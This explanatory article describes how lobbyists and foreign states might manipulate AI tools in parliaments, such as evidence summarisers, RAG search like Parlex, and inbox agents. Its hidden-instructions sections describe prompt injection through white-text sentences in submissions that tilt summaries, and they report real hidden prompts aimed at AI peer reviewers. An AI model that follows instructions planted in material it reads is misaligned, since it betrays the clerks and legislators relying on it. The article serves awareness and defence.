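# Manipulation of AI systems used in legislatures by lobbyists and foreign actors

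## AI tools in legislatures and where outside text enters them

Legislatures receive more text than their members can read, including bills, amendments, committee evidence, letters, petitions and records of their own debates. Many now use artificial intelligence to summarise, search and sort this material, and to draft new documents. Manipulating such a tool means shaping the text it takes in to change what it produces, and through that what members know, say or vote for. Lobbyists, whose job is to influence legislation, have a motive to do this, and so do foreign governments with an interest in a bill.

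In May 2026 the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, brought together officials from 23 parliaments in Rome. Its summary of the meeting, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), cites preliminary survey data in which 88% of parliaments report using AI. Officials at the meeting described much of this use as informal and undeclared, with members and staff working in personal accounts, so a list of approved tools omits some of the tools they use.

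Staff of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, have developed a tool that summarises the written evidence sent to select committees, the groups of members who investigate a subject and report on it. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026), by the Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, describes the tool as a proof of concept that committees will test. Suppose that an inquiry into pesticide rules draws four hundred submissions, and a clerk with two days to brief the members asks the tool for a two-page summary of the main arguments. One submission comes from a trade association whose adviser knows that an AI tool will read it first. Besides trying to persuade the committee, the adviser can try to influence the tool, for instance by arranging for twenty allied groups to make the same point in different words, or by inserting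 a sentence addressed to the AI system. The members would then get a summary that makes the association's case look stronger than the evidence warrants, and they could not tell why from reading it.

The inquiry and the adviser are inventions. The trial is real, and Davies reports no attempt to manipulate it.

### How the tools work

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Copilot (Microsoft) are chatbots that run on LLMs. The software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model learns these probabilities first by training on a very large body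 of text, much of it from the web, and then through further training to follow instructions and give useful answers.

The prompt is all the text a model receives for one task. In the pesticide example, it contains the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the submissions. A person would see at once that these come from different people and that only the first two should direct the tool, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens. In the formula above, the clerk's words and the trade association's words are all to the right of the bar, and any of them can affect the next prediction. Developers insert markers between the parts and train models to treat some parts as instructions and others only as material. However, the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them is learned and can fail. LLMs lack the firmer barrier of a well-written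 database program, where the programmer passes commands and data through separate slots and the database never executes what arrives in the data slot.

This makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, text placed in material a model reads causes the model to follow the writer's instructions instead of its user's. Security researchers call the injection indirect when the text arrives inside a document or web page.

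Some tools in legislatures are text classifiers, which only assign each document one of a fixed set of labels, such as "supports the bill" or "opposes the bill". A classifier may be a small program trained for that one job or an LLM instructed to answer only with a label. Other tools search documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A passage about families who cannot afford heating has an embedding close to that of a question about fuel poverty, even if the two share no words. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems first search a collection for relevant passages and then have a model answer from them.

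An agent is a model that can take actions, such as opening files or sending email, as well as write text. Manipulating an agent could trigger such actions, while a manipulated summary can only misinform its reader. Officials at the IPU meeting named prompt injection as one of three risks that agents bring to parliaments, along with agents exceeding their intended powers and information leaking during a task. The meeting summary describes no case in which this warning had come true.

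### Chatbots for drafting, summaries and research

The most widespread tool, Microsoft Copilot, is also the least specialised. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using it in 2024 but made up to 6,000 licences available a year later, as Axios reported in *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* in September 2025. Offices could sign up from January 2026, and roughly half the licences are now in use, according to a Washington Post investigation of August 2026 that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. The House has also cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

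The Post's reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff and found AI used for most of what a congressional office does, including speeches, news releases, constituent mail and amendments. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions to ask them. The House has rules on AI use, but most of the people interviewed did not know them. In South Dakota's state senate, where members have no full-time staff, Senator Amber Hulse uses AI for policy research, constituent email, speeches and writing bills.

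The investigation also documents a confirmed incident, caused by carelessness rather than outside tampering. In summer 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staffer had pasted in a chatbot's entire answer. The incident is still relevant to manipulation because defenders of these tools usually cite human review as a safeguard, and whatever review there was missed a visibly broken first line. A well-written summary with a slight bias would have been much harder to catch.

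In a March 2026 memo, the office of the Senate Sergeant at Arms, which runs the chamber's administration, approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with Senate data and offered every employee a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the memo in full. From 2023 until then, staff could use chatbots only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data. According to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, these were the first tools to pass the upper tier of a two-tier risk framework that the Senate adopted in October 2025. Neither chamber publishes its list of approved tools or the tests a tool must pass, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone checked these products for resistance to manipulation.

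About 2,100 people in the European Parliament, roughly a fifth of the staff, use AI every day, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). In July several committee chairs complained that members and assistants were relying on it to draft amendments. They cited a surge in amendments needing translation and occasional references to laws that do not exist. The Parliament's administration had already switched off built-in AI features, including email summaries, on official devices in February because it could not guarantee where the data went, as Computing reported in *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. Its longer-term solution is its own platform, EPGenAI Hub. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, three of the platform's models run on the Parliament's own machines (Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral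 Small, from the French company Mistral), while others, including ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, run in outside data centres. Rollout was due to begin as early as September 2026, but no later news report confirms that it did.

Local hosting addresses concerns about where data goes, but it does not control what text the model is given. A lobbyist's position paper enters the token stream in the same way whether the model runs on the Parliament's own server or in an American data centre.

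The UK Parliament gives Microsoft's Copilot Chat to everyone with a parliamentary account, including members. In *House of Commons*, a written answer on behalf of the commission that runs the House, Smith (2025) said that officials' frequent uses include taking minutes, summarising and analysing data. He added that nobody keeps records of how people use the tool. If a planted sentence distorted a summary, investigators would have little evidence to examine.

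### Assistants connected to mail and files

The name Copilot covers two products, and outside text reaches them in different ways. Copilot Chat works only with what the user puts into the prompt, and the Senate memo states that it does not search email, shared folders or internal drives. A lobbyist's document reaches it only if a staffer pastes or uploads it. M365 Copilot, which the House offers to a limited number of staff in each office, can connect to a user's email and stored files. Once it is connected, anyone who knows the staffer's email address can put text within its reach by sending a message, even if the staffer never opens it.

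Some aides have connected AI tools to their communications themselves. One Republican aide quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer exported years of text messages and all his phone contacts into a personal Claude account and had Claude build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. The database updates with each new conversation, so the reporters contribute to it without knowing.

The UK Parliament has moved more slowly. Davies reports that, late in a trial of M365 Copilot, staff found that the tool's handling of document-sharing links might bring up material its user should not see, including papers under parliamentary privilege. The Parliament paused the full rollout to check old permissions, and now aims for 1,000 active users by April 2027. The flaw put confidentiality at risk. Manipulation is a separate risk, but it comes from the same feature, since the software retrieves text on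 its own from places nobody has recently inspected.

The same pilot included four agents. Three helped staff search research papers, the staff handbook and guidance for call handlers. The fourth was meant to manage an MP's inbox by sorting incoming email into casework, policy or campaign messages, and everything else. It would have forwarded casework to a caseworker automatically and drafted template replies to policy and campaign messages. Of the tools in this inventory, it comes closest to the case that worries security researchers, because strangers write the input and the output includes actions. Cost and complexity kept it from going live, and developers are rebuilding its functions with a cheaper Microsoft product.

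### Evidence, bills and public comments

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has probably gone furthest in fitting AI to the steps of lawmaking. Its AI suite, Ulysses, dates from 2018. It has more than 12,000 users, according to a notice for a talk by Almeida, who coordinates AI at the Chamber, and Pengue Filho. Apolitical's *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high-volume legislative tasks*, a case study written with AI assistance, describes the modules. The Chamber's legislative counsel receive more than 20,000 drafting requests a year, and one module routes these to the right specialists. Another groups overlapping amendments. A third groups public comments on bills from the Chamber's online polls by the argument they make, so that staff can survey opinion quickly. In December 2025 the Chamber added an internal chatbot for questions about its own rules and gave staff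 access to Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The Chamber has published no measurements of accuracy.

Generative models now do two further jobs there. The first is to write a consolidated summary of a bill, its justification, its amendments and any other bills attached to it, which used to take legislative consultants hours or days. *Ulysses* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that developers first had to extract text and tables from Word files, PDFs, scanned images and other formats. The model works from the extracted text, while the consultant who reviews the summary looks at the original page, which may differ. The second job is done by a set of AI agents that examine each incoming bill and draft its procedural route: whether to attach it to a similar bill, which of the 30 permanent committees should see it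 and in what order, and whether it needs a vote of the full house. The companion OECD entry describes the Chamber's clerks as "supervisors and validators". Only a bill's author enters text into this system directly, but an outside group can do so indirectly by supplying a deputy with a draft.

Large volumes of public submissions push legislatures toward AI tools. In New Zealand, a bill on the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi drew more than 300,000 submissions. That was more than the previous two parliaments had received in total, the Clerk of the House, David Wilson, told RNZ for *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025). As of July 2025, his office did not use AI on submissions. Each select committee decided for itself whether to use it, without central guidelines.

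Government departments had gone further. The Ministry for Regulation received 22,821 responses when it consulted on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill, before the bill reached Parliament. A research firm used an LLM to label each response as supporting, partially supporting, opposing or unclear. Ministry staff then read a sample of 939 for themes and looked separately at another 605. About 93% of the responses were in neither group, so the analysis of most responses depended almost entirely on the model's labels.

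Departments also handle evidence meant for Parliament. The Ministry of Social Development's *Transparency Notice* says its analysts may use AI features in MAXQDA, a text analysis program, to suggest themes in large sets of select committee submissions. The analysts give the software selected passages instead of whole documents, and they check every suggested theme against the original submissions. This is more cautious than asking a chatbot to summarise everything. The UK government has built a tool called Consult for similar work.

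### Searching the record: Parlex from query to summary

Few public bodies describe a RAG system in enough detail to follow it step by step, but the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has done so for Parlex, which searches parliamentary records. Parlex serves the government, and its roughly 400 registered pilot users are civil servants who work in ministers' private offices, handle relations with Parliament, or steer bills. Parliament supplies the data but does not run the tool. A legislature that wanted to search its own records could use the same design.

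DSIT's *Parlex*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes programs that collect new material every day from Parliament's public data services, supplemented by web scrapers. The main sources are Hansard, the official report of debates, from 2020 onward, and written questions with their answers from 2014 onward. Before any user asks a question, the system stores each text and its embedding in a search index. DSIT does not edit the material before adding it to the index.

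Suppose an official preparing a minister for a debate asks what members have said about the cost of heat pumps. Parlex converts the question into an embedding and compares it with the stored ones, using a method known as k-nearest neighbours: find the k texts whose numbers lie closest to those of the question. One common measure of closeness between a question q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings,

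cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls toward 0 as they have less to do with each other. DSIT does not specify which measure Parlex uses. The system ranks the results by relevance and shows them with their dates, scores and links to the original record.

If the official also wants a summary, Parlex assembles a prompt from the search results, facts about the members concerned, such as party and constituency, and, optionally, the user's own role and task. An LLM, a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then writes a summary that cites the retrieved items. Parlex outlines the model's text in pink on the screen. DSIT tells users to treat the summaries as a starting point and to check them against the originals.

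A planted passage can affect the answer only if the search ranks it among the texts nearest to the query and the model then uses it as evidence or as an instruction. Passages ranked lower never enter the prompt. Citations help readers catch claims the model made up, but a citation to a planted passage will be correct, and its link will work, if the passage is in the record.

Parlex's choice of sources protects it well, because outsiders cannot upload anything to Hansard. A lobbyist would have to persuade a member to say the text in a debate or table it in a question, publicly and under the member's own name. Outsiders can add text to other collections more easily. RNZ notes that New Zealand's Parliament publishes the submissions its select committees receive and keeps them in the permanent record. A search tool over that record would therefore retrieve text by anyone who had made a submission.

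The UK Parliament has begun to use related technology itself. The House of Commons office that processes written questions has been receiving up to 500 a day, compared with a historical average of about 300. Smith (2026) told the House in *Written Questions* that in May 2026 the office gained a feature that lists earlier questions with at least 80% similarity to a new one. Staff then decide whether the new question breaks the rule against asking what ministers have already answered. Because the feature only finds existing text and doesn't generate any, an attacker could do little beyond rewording a question to stay under the threshold. When an MP asked in August how accurate the feature was, Smith gave no figure and said only that the office finds it helpful with identical and near-identical texts.

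In October 2024, the European Parliament chose Claude to run an assistant for its historical archives. The assistant runs on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and answers questions from anyone who visits the Parliament's website. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained the test documents and criticised the project in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). The Parliament had tested Claude on thirty questions in French, and Claude got the first president of the European Commission wrong. The ICCL's criticism concerns ordinary errors and missing assessments, but a test of thirty ordinary questions also doesn't show how the assistant behaves when a document in its collection contains text written to manipulate it.

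### Where outside text gets in

Outside text can enter through a model's training data or through live web search, both of which lie outside any legislature's own systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren looks up demographic figures in ChatGPT. The answers to such questions can come from either source. Training data is the more remote of the two. DSIT, for example, used GPT-4o for Parlex as OpenAI had made it, without training a model of its own, so Parlex came with whatever had gone into GPT-4o's training.

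The table lists all five entry points. Submitted documents and public input overlap, since a letter to a committee can be either. This section treats a text as a submitted document if staff ask the tools for its content, and as public input if they use the tools to sort, group or count it in bulk with other texts.

| Entry point | Tools that read it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Submitted documents**: committee evidence, briefing papers, draft bills and amendments from outside groups | Any chatbot into which staff paste or upload a file; the Lords evidence summaries (trial); M365 Copilot, through connected mail and files; the bill summaries and routing agents in Ulysses | Anyone who can send a document to a committee or an office. For bills and amendments, an outsider needs a member to adopt the text |
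| **Public input**: consultation responses, comments, petitions, letters | The Ulysses module that groups comments; LLM labelling and theme-finding in New Zealand ministries; chatbots that sort constituent mail in Congress; the UK inbox agent (never live) | Any member of the public, and any campaign that can mobilise or imitate many of them |
| **Legislative corpus**: laws, bills, debates, questions, published evidence, research papers | Parlex (for government); the Commons duplicate-question detector; the European Parliament's archive assistant; the Ulysses search for similar bills | Members and staff directly. Outsiders through a member who repeats their words, or through evidence that the legislature publishes |
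| **Web search** | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, wherever staff use them with web search switched on | Anyone who can publish a web page, provided the search engine ranks it high enough |
| **Model training data** | Every LLM in the rows above, through the company that trained it | Anyone whose text the developer collects. The legislature has no say in the selection |

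## Who might manipulate these tools, and what they can reach

Anyone can send a committee a document or publish a web page, but few people have a reason to use either to manipulate a legislature's AI tools, and those few differ in what they can do and what they risk. Security researchers describe them with a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, divides a threat model into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The US standards institute NIST uses much the same division, according to an OECD summary. A legislature needs to add a fourth part, the attacker's constraints, because its likely attackers include organisations with clients and a reputation to lose.

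In the pesticide example, the goal is the change the trade association wants in the clerk's summary. Knowledge covers which tool the clerk uses and what the clerk will ask it. Access covers the entry points the association can write to, and constraints include the law, the association's budget and the risk of exposure.

Laboratory studies assume what an attacker knows and can reach. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker knows the exact question a user will ask and can add one document per question to the collection, but cannot see or change the rest of the system. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker adds a single document without even knowing what topics users will ask about. A lobbyist's knowledge probably falls between the two, since a committee publishes the subject of its inquiry and the clerk's questions are easy to guess roughly. *ToxicRAG* leaves open whether a real system would let an outsider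 add a document. In a legislature, that depends on the collection. An outsider can add to published committee evidence, but needs a member's help to add to the record of debates.

### Tilting, swamping and extracting

An attacker can have three kinds of goal, which *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes from classical computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker has chosen, such as a summary tilted toward the trade association. An attack on availability makes the system fail or refuse when people use it properly, for instance by swamping it with submissions. An attack on confidentiality extracts protected material, such as a committee's draft report from an assistant connected to the committee's files.

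A lobbyist may gain more from a slight bias in a summary than from an obvious one. Suppose the pesticide summary says that "most" witnesses wanted a longer transition period when only several did. The members may then settle on three years instead of two, which could be all the association wanted. If the summary reads like the association's press release, the clerk will probably discard it, go back to the submissions and ask what happened.

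A rough formula makes the comparison clearer. Let p be the chance that the attack works, b the benefit if it does, q the chance of exposure and c the cost of exposure. The expected gain is

p·b − q·c.

A dramatic failure pushes q toward 1. It also pushes p toward 0, because the staff redo the work. A small tilt has a lower b but keeps q close to 0, and the lobbyist can try again on the next bill. Nobody knows these quantities for a legislature, but the argument depends only on their rough sizes.

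The cost c varies most between attackers. A lobbyist depends on access, and a committee that catches an association tampering with its tools can stop inviting it. Rival groups read the published evidence closely and would gladly report the tampering. A hostile foreign service has no such access to lose. In December 2023 a British minister told the House of Commons that the government was responding to Russian hacking by sanctioning two individuals and summoning the Russian ambassador (Hansard, *Cyber Interference*, 2023). After hackers broke into the Australian parliament's network in 2019, an executive at the security firm FireEye told Fortune (2019) that disclosure alone "offers little deterrence for attackers".

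Exposure might even help a hostile state. If the state wants citizens to distrust their parliament, news that somebody has corrupted the parliament's AI tools serves that aim, and c becomes negative. A friendly government lobbying for an arms sale is in a position closer to the trade association's.

### Three actors

The table applies the threat model to a registered lobbyist or trade association, a covert influence firm working for a client, and a foreign government. The entries are inferences from how such actors usually work, because no legislature has reported catching one manipulating an AI tool.

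| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered lobbyist or trade association** | A small tilt on a few bills (integrity); sometimes an early look at drafts (confidentiality) | Procedure, timetable and people, often in detail; perhaps which product the staff use, rarely its standing instructions | Submitted documents and public input in its own name; draft bills through a willing member; published evidence; its own website | Its name is on what it sends; rivals check it; it needs to be welcome next year; lobbying rules |
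| **Covert influence firm** | Whatever the client pays for, most likely a tilt that seems to come from the public (integrity) | What the client passes on; experience from other campaigns; its own trials on commercial chatbots | Public input under borrowed or invented names; documents sent through front groups; networks of websites | The client's budget; laws on fraud and foreign agents; exposure ends the contract, though the firm can reopen under a new name |
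| **Foreign government, directly or through proxies** | All three goals, and possibly a visible failure for its own sake | The public record, plus anything its hackers steal | Everything above through proxies; web content on a scale that may reach training data; internal mail and files after a break-in | Sanctions and diplomatic protest; its text must not look foreign if it is to persuade |

The US Congress does not publish its lists of approved AI tools, but journalists have reported many of the tools. In September 2026, for instance, McDaniel reported for NPR, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools*, that Senate offices have chatbots like ChatGPT but no authorisation for anything more advanced. An influence firm can subscribe to the same chatbots and see how they summarise a draft before sending it to an office. These tests are only approximate,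 because the firm cannot see the office's own instructions to the chatbot.

The draft-bill route is already in heavy use. Outside advocacy groups increasingly use chatbots to help write legislation, according to Raw Story's *Insider warns Congress flooded with 'absolutely terrifying' legislation written by AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. This shows that outsiders' text enters the drafting process, but it doesn't imply any attempt to deceive.

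The rows overlap in practice. *Cybersecurity for parliaments* (Fitsilis, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, notes that some governments hire criminal groups for cyberattacks so that they can deny responsibility. A lobbyist could hire an influence firm for the same reason. Some influence work is done openly, however. The American firm Clock Tower X registered its contract to shape chatbots' answers on behalf of Israel.

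### State attacks on parliaments' ordinary systems

Foreign governments' ability and motive to break into parliaments' systems are well documented, although the evidence concerns email and networks, not AI. In early 2015 hackers sent the German Bundestag an email disguised as a United Nations news bulletin. It carried malicious software that spread through the network undetected until May. The hackers took more than 16 gigabytes of data. Fitsilis and colleagues report that German and British authorities attributed the attack to APT28, a group they link to Russian military intelligence. Norway's foreign minister blamed Russia for a 2020 intrusion into the email of the Storting, the country's parliament. A second breach there in 2021 used a flaw in Microsoft's mail software that several criminal groups were exploiting around the world, so it is much weaker evidence of a state's interest in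 parliaments.

A 2017 attack on the UK Parliament came closest to reaching the material AI tools now process. The hackers guessed weak passwords, and an unpublished British intelligence assessment reportedly identified Iran as the likely source. The House of Commons counted 39 affected accounts, including a select committee's mailbox, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Parliament hack*. The House warned more than 70 people who had sent personal information to that mailbox. Fitsilis and colleagues count 26 affected users, and both figures may be right, because one person can have access to several mailboxes.

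Attacks have continued in 2026. In March, bne IntelliNews' *Iran-linked hackers reportedly targeted Albanian parliament email system* (2026) reported that Albania's cyber security authority had linked an attack on the parliament's email to Homeland Justice, a group with ties to Iran. In Australia, hackers tricked users into handing over verification codes and took over an MP's messaging account. An official quoted in Michael West Media's *MP's messaging account hacked by 'foreign state actor'* said the evidence pointed to a foreign state.

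In other cases, no attacker has been publicly identified. Canada's signals intelligence agency declined to name anyone for an August 2025 breach at the House of Commons, according to Information Security Buzz. In October 2026 intruders entered three mailboxes at Italy's Chamber of Deputies, including Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's parliamentary account, and *Hackers breach Meloni's parliamentary email in Italy* (2026) lists the culprits as unknown. Neither breach should be counted as a state attack.

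These incidents are relevant to the knowledge and access columns of the table. An intelligence service that has read a committee's mail knows the committee's timetable and who writes to it. None of the reports describes an intruder who went on to manipulate an AI tool, and the older attacks happened before parliaments had such tools.

### Why a legislature is hard to defend

A legislature mostly cannot protect its AI tools by blocking senders it distrusts, as a bank can, because it has to accept text from anyone. Its adversaries are also often legitimate participants. A trade association, for example, has every right to submit evidence on pesticides, and the committee may need its technical data even if it suspects the association of trying to manipulate the AI summary.

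Openness also helps attackers plan. Committees announce what they are investigating, when submissions close and who will give evidence, and they publish much of what they receive. An attacker can sometimes tell whether an earlier attempt worked by reading the resulting report. Openness helps with defence too, because opponents and journalists can inspect the same documents.

Responsibility for security within a parliament is also divided, as Hedi Touati, who heads information security at the Parliament of Canada, discusses in a chapter of the guide by Fitsilis and colleagues. Political parties run their own systems inside parliament, and administrators cannot impose security controls on members because constitutional privileges protect them. Even requiring a second proof of identity at login can take long negotiation, and during an incident it may be unclear who can authorise a response.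 A central IT office could choose a well-defended summarising tool but have no control over the chatbot a member's aide uses.

Deadlines make all this worse. The clerk with four hundred submissions and two eight-hour days has 2.4 minutes for each, which leaves no time to write the briefing. If the clerk had to check the tool's summary against every original, there would be no reason to use the tool.

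### Persuasion and manipulation

Lobbyists may lawfully try to change members' minds, so a definition of manipulation that covers every attempt to influence an AI summary would include lobbying. Influence seems to become manipulation when the text is hidden from human readers, is submitted under a false identity, or addresses the AI system instead of the reader.

A hard case shows how well these tests work. Suppose the association opens its submission with a half-page summary in short, plain sentences, each making one claim and giving its source. The adviser wrote it this way because AI tools tend to carry such passages over into their summaries. The text is visible and the association has signed it, so it easily passes the first two tests.

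The third test is less clear, because "addressing the machine" can mean writing with an AI tool in mind or giving it instructions. The adviser certainly did the first, but the sentences give reasons for a policy, and a member can weigh those reasons, check the sources and disagree. A sentence telling an AI tool to rank the submission first would be manipulation even in large type on the first page, because it instructs someone else's assistant and gives the member no reasons to weigh.

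On this view, the half-page summary is ordinary advocacy. Lobbyists have always written for whoever reads first, which is why reports have executive summaries and press releases have headlines. Clear writing helps human readers too, and any other group can write the same kind of summary. Writing for a machine is also becoming less unusual. Fitsilis and colleagues observe that the public increasingly uses AI to write to politicians, and they foresee AI systems corresponding with each other, with doubtful effects on democratic debate.

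A rich association can test fifty versions of a submission on the chatbot the committee uses and send the one that does best. If that version does best because of a quirk in the model rather than because it is clearer, the association gains an advantage that no member can see or discount. This seems closer to manipulation, but a committee could not tell the tuned version from a well-written one, so a rule against tuning would be unenforceable. The better remedy is probably a tool whose summaries depend less on phrasing.

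The other two criteria, concealment and false attribution, also need care. Hidden text can be innocent, since many PDFs contain image descriptions for blind readers or a text layer behind a scanned page. Concealment matters when the hidden words differ in substance from what a sighted reader sees. Likewise, twenty real groups can agree to make the same point, but it is false attribution if the association invents the groups or signs for real ones without asking.

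### What the Inter-Parliamentary Union lists, and what it leaves out

Parliaments looking for an official list of threats are likely to start with the IPU's AI guidelines, published in December 2024 (IPU, 2024). *Security management*, the part for technical staff, describes parliaments as potential targets for "national and international interest groups", so the guidelines cover lobbyists as well as spies. The accompanying page on the parliamentary context warns that groups may manipulate AI systems that handle public input, and that attackers may use AI tools to bias research.

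The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) describes nine types of attack. Four alter the input to a working system: adversarial, evasion, transfer and data manipulation attacks. The IPU's example is an impostor who fools a facial recognition system and votes as an MP. Data poisoning corrupts the training data, so that a model might send a proposal to the wrong committee. Model inversion and membership inference extract information about the training data, possibly including how an MP voted in a secret ballot. A denial-of-service attack could bring down a parliament's public chatbot during a popular debate. The ninth type is misuse of AI assistants, such as when a group with a stake in a matter before parliament attacks a clerk's AI assistant.

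That last case closely resembles the pesticide example, but the IPU does not explain how the group would do it. The list omits prompt injection, including instructions hidden in submitted documents. Its definition of data poisoning is also narrower than usual, since it leaves out texts added to a collection that a tool searches. The recommended countermeasures have the same gaps.

Training data poisoning has happened outside legislatures. NIST (2025) describes how Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and how attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from what strangers sent them. A legislature's classifier would have the same weakness if its developers retrained it on incoming comments, but a tool like Parlex, which uses a model that has finished training, would not.

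The date of the IPU guidelines is a weaker excuse for leaving out prompt injection. Only a month after the IPU announced them, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) listed indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Fitsilis and colleagues have since applied the warning to parliaments in a guide, where Leonidas Kallipolitis describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI drafting assistant picks up hidden instructions from a template or a footnote and adds unrequested obligations to a bill. In the other, an assistant subtly alters a summary of a debate before an MP votes. He cites no parliament where either has occurred.

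## Hidden instructions in documents sent to a legislature

Kallipolitis's two cases are hypothetical, but the technique behind them is simple. In the pesticide inquiry, for example, the trade association's adviser could add one sentence to its submission, in white text on the white page, instructing any AI tool that reads it to present the association's view as the view of most witnesses.

### From the inbox to the summary

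The committee receives the file by email. A virus scanner raises no alarm, because the file contains no malicious code, only words.

Software then converts the file to plain text. A PDF stores characters together with their position, size and colour, but the converter normally keeps only the characters, so the white sentence looks like the text around it. The law firm Harris Beach Murtha explains the trick this way in *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), and says the same happens with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads letters from a picture of the page. That is doubtful, because OCR should usually miss white letters on a white background, just as a person does. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) recommends comparing the converted text with the OCR text because a mismatch can expose hidden text.

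Next, the tool assembles the prompt. Write s for the developer's standing instructions, r for the clerk's request and d₁ to d₄₀₀ for the submissions. The model picks each token of the summary using the probabilities

P(next token | s, r, d₁, d₂, …, d₄₀₀).

Suppose a clerk asks a model to summarise documents sent to a legislature, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to favour an association. The clerk's request makes a balanced summary more likely, while the hidden instruction makes one that favours the association more likely. The model has only a learned tendency to prioritise the clerk's request, so the wording of the hidden instruction or the choice of model can change which one it follows. The model may also partly follow both, producing an otherwise fair summary that changes "several witnesses" to "most witnesses".

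A tool that cannot fit four hundred submissions into one prompt might summarise them in batches and then summarise the summaries. If a sentence planted in one submission manipulates the summary of its batch, the second round uses that summary as input, and nothing in it looks like an instruction because the tool wrote it.

The clerk receives two pages that show no sign of the hidden instruction. A response to a public consultation could contain a similar instruction, and if the AI tool had access to the committee's files, the sender could use it to request those files instead of a favourable summary.

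### Why the clerk does not see it

White type is one of several ways to hide an instruction. In May 2026 CIJMG, a research centre of the state courts in Minas Gerais, Brazil, sent judges a technical note on hidden instructions, *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026). It lists minute or transparent type, text underneath other elements of the page, and comments in a file's properties. It also lists visible places that few people read, such as image captions, bibliographies and the last pages of long documents. Someone could therefore put an instruction in a submission's sixty pages of annexes without disguising the text.

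*Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first academic account of attacks that use hidden instructions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) summarises the routes it identified. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page for a model to find, email them to a tool that will process them, trick a user into pasting them, or plant a small instruction that leads the model to a larger one. A committee submission works much like the email. In March 2023, according to Lin, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot produce false information. Job applicants soon began putting white text in their résumés to influence screening software.

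### Attempts in publishing and business

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to The Japan Times, the papers came from 14 universities in eight countries, and most were in computer science. The researchers expected some reviewers to hand the job to a chatbot, and they wanted it to praise the paper.

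Lin ran his own search on 7 July and found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten contained only a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three gave the model an outline of the review, including strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Several papers shared identical wording, which suggests to Lin that researchers copied it from each other. Searches of four other preprint servers found none. He treats 18 as a minimum because an author could hide the text in the reviewers' copy and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

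One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden text as a countermeasure against "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it. Lin answers that a real trap would make the AI do something conspicuous that doesn't benefit the author, such as reviewing a different paper. All 18 hidden instructions would have benefited the author. A lobbyist caught with hidden text might well offer the same excuse, and a committee could apply Lin's test.

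The publishers' policies that Lin reviewed mostly set rules for reviewers. Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the reviewer disclosed it. Among the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. Starting with its 2026 meeting, a large AI conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence openly gives every paper an AI-written review, without a score, alongside the human ones. Lin wants explicit penalties for authors too. He classes hidden prompts as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabricating data.

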